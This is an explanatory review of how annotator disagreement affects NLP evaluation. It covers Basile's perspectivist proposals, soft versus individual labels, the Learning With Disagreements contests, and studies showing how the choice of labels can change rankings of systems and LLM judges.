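Aggregation can also reverse the order of two systems that each give a single answer, if the annotators are unevenly split. Resnick and colleagues prove this with a deliberately crude example, in which one classifier always answers "positive" and another always answers "negative". On 35 percent of the items, 90 percent of people would say "positive"; on the rest, 30 percent would. The first classifier is slightly better, because it agrees with a randomly chosen person 51 percent of the time and the second does so 49 percent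 of the time. But if researchers score them against the majority of three people, the first gets 48.1 percent and the second 51.9. The vote turns a 70 percent preference for "negative" into a "negative" label about 78 percent of the time, which inflates the second classifier's score. Larger panels make this worse, and the scores approach 35 and 65 percent as the panel grows.

This supports testing against individual labels better than anything in Basile's simulation does, because the two classifiers stay fixed and only the scoring changes. But it depends on his premise, since Resnick and colleagues assume in this proof that every person's label is a valid judgment and that a classifier is useful to the extent that it agrees with people. If each item has a right answer, they find no panel size that always ranks classifiers correctly, and they advise researchers to get the true answers if at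 all possible.

An example built to produce a reversal doesn't show how often reversals happen. They were rare in the simulations in *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026). Even with up to 40 percent adversarial annotators, majority vote and two more elaborate methods all ranked the systems with over 98.8 percent accuracy. Majority vote did worse than the others when the systems were close in quality. These simulations assume that every item has a hidden correct grade, so they test how well voting works with bad annotators, not with sincere differences of opinion. They still suggest that the choice of labels matters most when systems are close in quality, or when one system, like System Y, can do something that a single label cannot reward.

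Chris Welty, who argued against assuming a single correct label in 2015, has since built a simulator for such comparisons with colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) explains that the simulator compares two models that really differ and checks whether a test of a given size would detect the difference. The researchers varied the number of items and used between 1 and 500 annotators per item. They found that spending money on more items is generally better for matching the majority vote, but that capturing the range of opinion requires more annotators per item, often more than the ten in Basile's simulation.

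## Testing against real annotators

Basile defined the groups of simulated annotators himself. For the longer version of the paper, he took real labels and used an algorithm to look for the groups. The data are 24,786 English tweets. Three crowd workers had labelled each one "hate", "offensive" or "neither".

### Two models from one set of tweets

Basile first turns each annotator into a row of numbers, with three positions per tweet, one for each label. The label the annotator chose gets 1 and the other two get −1. All three get 0 if the annotator didn't label the tweet. To compare two annotators, he multiplies their rows position by position and adds up the results. A tweet on which they chose the same label adds 3 to the total (1 + 1 + 1), a tweet on which they differed subtracts 1 (−1 − 1 + 1), and a tweet that only one or neither of them labelled adds nothing. Dividing the total by the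 product of the two rows' Euclidean lengths gives their cosine similarity. The k-means algorithm then sorts the annotators into two groups, putting those with similar rows together.

The zeros cause a problem that Basile does not discuss. Suppose annotators A and B labelled the same 100 tweets and agreed on 60. Their total is 60 × 3 − 40 = 140, and their similarity is 140/300, or about 0.47. If A and C have no tweets in common, their similarity is 0, even if they would have agreed on everything. With three annotators per tweet, most pairs in a large crowd share few tweets or none, so the groups may partly reflect who happened to work on the same tweets.

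Basile set aside a random 20 percent of the tweets for testing. For the rest, he took a majority vote within each group, which gave him two sets of training labels. Where a group had no label for a tweet, or two conflicting ones, he used the majority label from all three annotators. He trained one BERT model on each set. The two models gave different labels to about 7.2 percent of the test tweets, or some 360. On 101 of these, one model predicted "hate" and the other "neither", 15 in one direction and 86 in the other.

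He read these 101 tweets with help from native English speakers of various backgrounds. In one set he found several slurs he associates with Black American speakers, and in the other, derogatory terms he associates with white Americans. He takes this as a sign that the models had learned two perspectives, but warns that the inspection was not very systematic and the sample was small. His word lists also don't fit his description neatly, since the first includes a slur against Black people and the second a disparaging word for rural white people.

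The gap-filling is a more serious weakness. With three labels per tweet, the two training sets can differ only when one annotator is in one group and the other two are in the other. If the two agree with each other but not with the lone annotator, the sets get different labels. If the two disagree, Basile fills their group's gap with the overall majority label, which will match the lone annotator's unless all three labels differ. So wherever the training sets differ, one group's "perspective" on the tweet is a single person's label, and a careless click has the same effect as a sincere opinion.

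Splitting the annotators at random would also have produced two models that disagree on some tweets. Training one model twice on the same labels, from different random starting points, would probably do the same. Basile reports neither comparison, so readers can't tell how much of the 7.2 percent comes from the annotators' different perspectives. He also gives no accuracy for either model, although his third proposition calls for tests against individual labels.

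To make the two models' results easier to explain, Basile proposes a combined classifier that gives a label only when they agree. When they disagree, it would instead show two sets of tweets that divided the groups, to illustrate that someone who finds the first set hateful would probably find the new tweet hateful too, while someone who finds the second set harmless would probably find it harmless. This seems better suited to a human moderator than the inclusive classifier, which flags every tweet the groups disagree on. Basile writes in his abstract of a "beneficial impact" on explainability, but he only sketches the design and reports no trial with users.

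### Soft labels and individual labels

In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile and colleagues describe two ways to test a system without a gold standard. One uses soft labels, the shares of annotators who chose each label. If three of five annotators call a tweet hateful, its soft label is 0.6 "hateful" and 0.4 "not hateful". The tester measures how close the system's probabilities come to these shares. The other, which they call "more extreme", is Basile's 2020 scheme, in which the system must predict each annotator's label.

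An example with four annotators shows how much the two can differ. The annotators label a tweet 1, 0, 0 and 1. One system predicts the wrong label for every annotator, and another predicts 1 for all of them.

| | Labels for the four annotators | Share of 1s | Distance from the true soft label | Annotators it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 50% | – | – |
| First system | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 50% | 0 | 4 of 4 |
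| Second system | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 1 | 2 of 4 |

The distance is the sum of the gaps between the true and predicted shares, which here are 0.5 for the label 1 and 0.5 for the label 0. The first system gets a perfect soft-label score but a lower individual score than the second. But a system that predicts every annotator correctly always gets the soft label right too.

The better test depends on what the system is for. A platform needs only the soft label to estimate what share of its readers a comment will offend, but a filter that adapts to each user needs individual predictions.

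Basile defends both methods by comparing them with machine translation, where researchers accepted long ago that a sentence has several good translations and that a test should allow for them. The comparison fits soft labels and individual labels only loosely, because a translation program can do well by matching any one of the good translations, while a system under Basile's scheme has to match every annotator.

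The annotators' own inconsistency also limits individual scoring. If the 25 percent inconsistency rate from the survey by Xu and Jurgens applied equally to every item in a yes-or-no task, each person would give their usual answer about 85 percent of the time. Even a system that always predicted each person's usual answer would get about 15 percent of the labels wrong.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

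The approach got its name in September 2021, when Basile, Cabitza and colleagues argued for "data perspectivism" in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Ground truthing means making the reference labels that a system learns from. Basile and his colleagues cite the longer version of his 2020 paper for the idea that disagreement can come from a task's subjectivity, and that testers should therefore take account of it.

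They distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers gather the judgments of several people but may still merge them into one label. In the strong form, they keep all the labels for training or testing. The weak form therefore includes majority voting and even meetings where experts talk through their differences and settle on one answer, both of which Basile had attacked a year earlier. Only the strong form meets his demands. The paper classes his own earlier reweighting of polarized tweets as weak and his inclusive classifier as strong.

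The paper extends the argument to medicine, where disagreement is also common. For example, agreement among specialists who graded ovarian cancer slides had a kappa of only 0.25. In a shorter version with the same title for the AAAI conference, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) add a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images. No expert agreed with the majority on more than 89 percent of the images.

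But medicine needs a different argument, because a patient either has a tumor or does not, whereas people who disagree about whether a tweet is offensive may all be right. Cabitza and colleagues distrust the majority in medical cases because most raters may be wrong and the real experts outnumbered. That is a good reason to keep every label, but also to give some more weight than others. The 2023 version says that the merged label should ideally reflect everyone's judgment "equally", but also suggests weighting votes by the raters' confidence or accuracy. Basile's first proposition avoids this conflict because it covers only differences of opinion.

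Both versions associate subjectivity with low agreement scores, although Basile had argued in 2020 that these scores mix opinions with mistakes. They list as open problems how to separate the two and when this is possible at all. The 2021 version is also less careful than Basile was about the tweet experiment. It describes the patterns he found as helping to identify the annotators' social backgrounds, but he looked only at the tweets and never compared the groups with any record of who the annotators were.

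Basile recommends that projects let annotators choose several labels or none, recruit people of different backgrounds, record how confident they are, and report how they were recruited and paid. For yes-or-no tasks, he suggests at least 12 annotators so that a majority can be statistically significant. He admits that this costs more and that the results are harder to evaluate.

Both versions present this advice as complementary to the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, a joint initiative to promote such research. Its signatories recommend creating and distributing non-aggregated datasets, which is close to Basile's second proposition.

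### The contests

Basile's third proposition, about testing, took longer to catch on. A series of contests called Learning With Disagreements gave research teams datasets that included individual annotators' labels. The first contest, in 2021, combined language and image tasks, of which only humor was subjective. It scored systems on both single labels and soft labels. The second, in 2023, used only texts on subjective matters such as misogyny and hate speech, and included Arabic as well as English. Thirty teams submitted entries.

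The third contest made the prediction of each annotator's label an official task, alongside the prediction of soft labels. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe it; Basile was one of the organizers. For yes-or-no labels, their error rate for one item simplifies to:

error rate = (|t₁ − p₁| + |t₂ − p₂| + … + |tₐ − pₐ|) / a

Here a is the number of annotators who labelled the item, t is an annotator's true label and p is the system's prediction for that annotator. The result is the share of annotators whose labels the system predicted wrongly, so the first system in the four-annotator example would score 4/4 = 1. The organizers average this over all items. For answers on a scale, they divide each gap by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 6, predicting 3 for someone who answered 5 gives an error of 2/5, or 0.4.

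The scores below compare the best systems with two baselines, one that always gives the most frequent answer in the training data and one that guesses at random. Lower scores are better.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Annotators | Best system | Most frequent answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.352 |
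| MultiPICo | Whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
| Paraphrase | How close two questions are in meaning, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| VariErr NLI | Whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or neither | 500 | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.497 |

Leonardelli and colleagues write that 15 teams took part, 11 of them in the annotator-level task. Their results list only 13 teams, 9 of them in that task, so the higher figures probably include the two baselines. Four of the nine ranked above the most-frequent-answer baseline overall, and five ranked below it. Some of those five had skipped a dataset and received the random baseline's score for it.

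*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), a paper on grouping annotators by how much they agree, describes building such systems by training a separate model for each annotator or group, or one network with an output for each annotator. It also calls majority vote the most commonly used baseline. The contest's overall winner, Opt-ICL, instead gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt, then asked how that person would label the new item. These earlier labels helped a great deal, while age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. However, another team, McMaster, found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller model.

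The irony results are the most relevant to Basile's case, since irony is one of his examples of a subjective task, but they are also the least encouraging. Opt-ICL was the only system that did significantly better than giving everyone the most frequent answer, and it lowered the error only from 31.6 to 28.9 percent. Some of the remaining error must come from people's inconsistency, but if the rough figure of 15 percent is close to right, much of it has other causes.

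The much larger gains on the last two datasets may not carry over to annotators who provide only labels. The four annotators there also wrote explanations for their labels, and the three best systems used these as input, even though an explanation can come close to revealing the label.

The BoN Appetit team's irony results show that the gap between soft and individual labels also occurs in practice. The team beat the most-frequent-answer baseline on soft labels, with a distance of 0.466 against 0.518, but did far worse than the baseline on individual annotators, with an error rate of 0.414 against 0.316. It predicted fairly well how many people would see irony, but was bad at predicting which people would. The PromotionGo team used no information about individual annotators and still tied with Opt-ICL for first place on the soft labels for irony.

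Beating the baselines does not show that a model of individuals is better than a good classifier that predicts the majority label for everybody, because neither baseline uses the text. The contest also does not test predictions for new people, since all the annotators in the test data had also appeared in the training data. This matters because a real hate-speech filter would mostly serve people who have never labelled anything for it.

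### Does the choice of labels change the winner?

The direct test of Basile's argument for anyone choosing a system would be to rank the same systems twice, once against majority labels and once against each annotator's labels. Recent studies come close to this but don't quite do it.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied language models that rate other models' outputs in place of people. Developers usually choose such a "judge" by how well it matches merged human ratings. Guerdan and colleagues object that the human raters had to pick one answer even if they found two reasonable. They prefer to ask raters for every answer they find acceptable, which they call a response set.

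The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose 40 percent of raters call a comment toxic and 60 percent do not, but 30 percent of the second group would also have accepted "toxic". The share of people who find "toxic" a reasonable answer is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. A filter that removes comments above 50 percent would keep this one based on the 40 percent who chose "toxic", but remove it based on the 58 percent who find that answer reasonable.

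Guerdan and colleagues found, across 11 rating tasks and nine models, that judges chosen by the usual ratings performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen by response sets. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh on toxicity, while response sets ranked Mistral Small first. On other tasks both methods picked the same judge. The researchers calculated the response sets from existing ratings rather than collecting them from people. To do this, they tried a range of assumptions about how many raters would have accepted a second answer, and the reversals are only as reliable as those assumptions. The models are also several generations old.

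This supports Basile's attack on the single label but shows a limit of his remedy. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the response sets from ratings that allowed only one answer, unless the instructions told raters what to do when several seemed right. Publishing every individual label would not help, because the labels leave out the other answers raters would have accepted. Soft labels helped somewhat. The best way of scoring against them came close to scoring against response sets, as long as fewer than about 20 to 30 percent of raters would have accepted the other answer. A cheaper fix is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option before labelling starts.

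Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, asked whether it matters who the annotators are. In a dataset called MultiPref, two crowd workers and two experts had each compared pairs of answers from six language models. Jha kept the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these and named opposite winners on 9.2 percent. Yet the ranking of the six models was the same whichever group's labels Jha used, and the same was true of a second dataset with six other models.

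The six models' scores were mostly far enough apart that the choice of annotators did not affect their order. Switching from experts to crowd workers typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, which Jha calculates had a 28 percent chance of changing the order. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance would be 86 percent, and with twenty a change would be almost certain. These estimates assume that the shifts for different models are independent. They concern a switch between groups of annotators, not between merged and individual labels, but the same reasoning applies to any change of labels that moves scores by a couple of points.

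A theoretical result in the STABLEVAL paper also depends on the spacing between systems' scores. Bonagiri and colleagues state that if even one item's majority label depends on a single vote, leaving out annotators at random will sometimes change the ranking. Their proof sketch also requires the systems' scores to be close together. If one system leads another by 20 points on a test of 1,000 items, changing one label cannot reverse their order.

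Jha tried to include two more datasets, HelpSteer2 and PRISM, but could not. HelpSteer2 had been released with only merged scores and no record of who gave them, which is the practice Basile's second proposition would end. In PRISM, only one person had rated each conversation, so there was no disagreement to publish.
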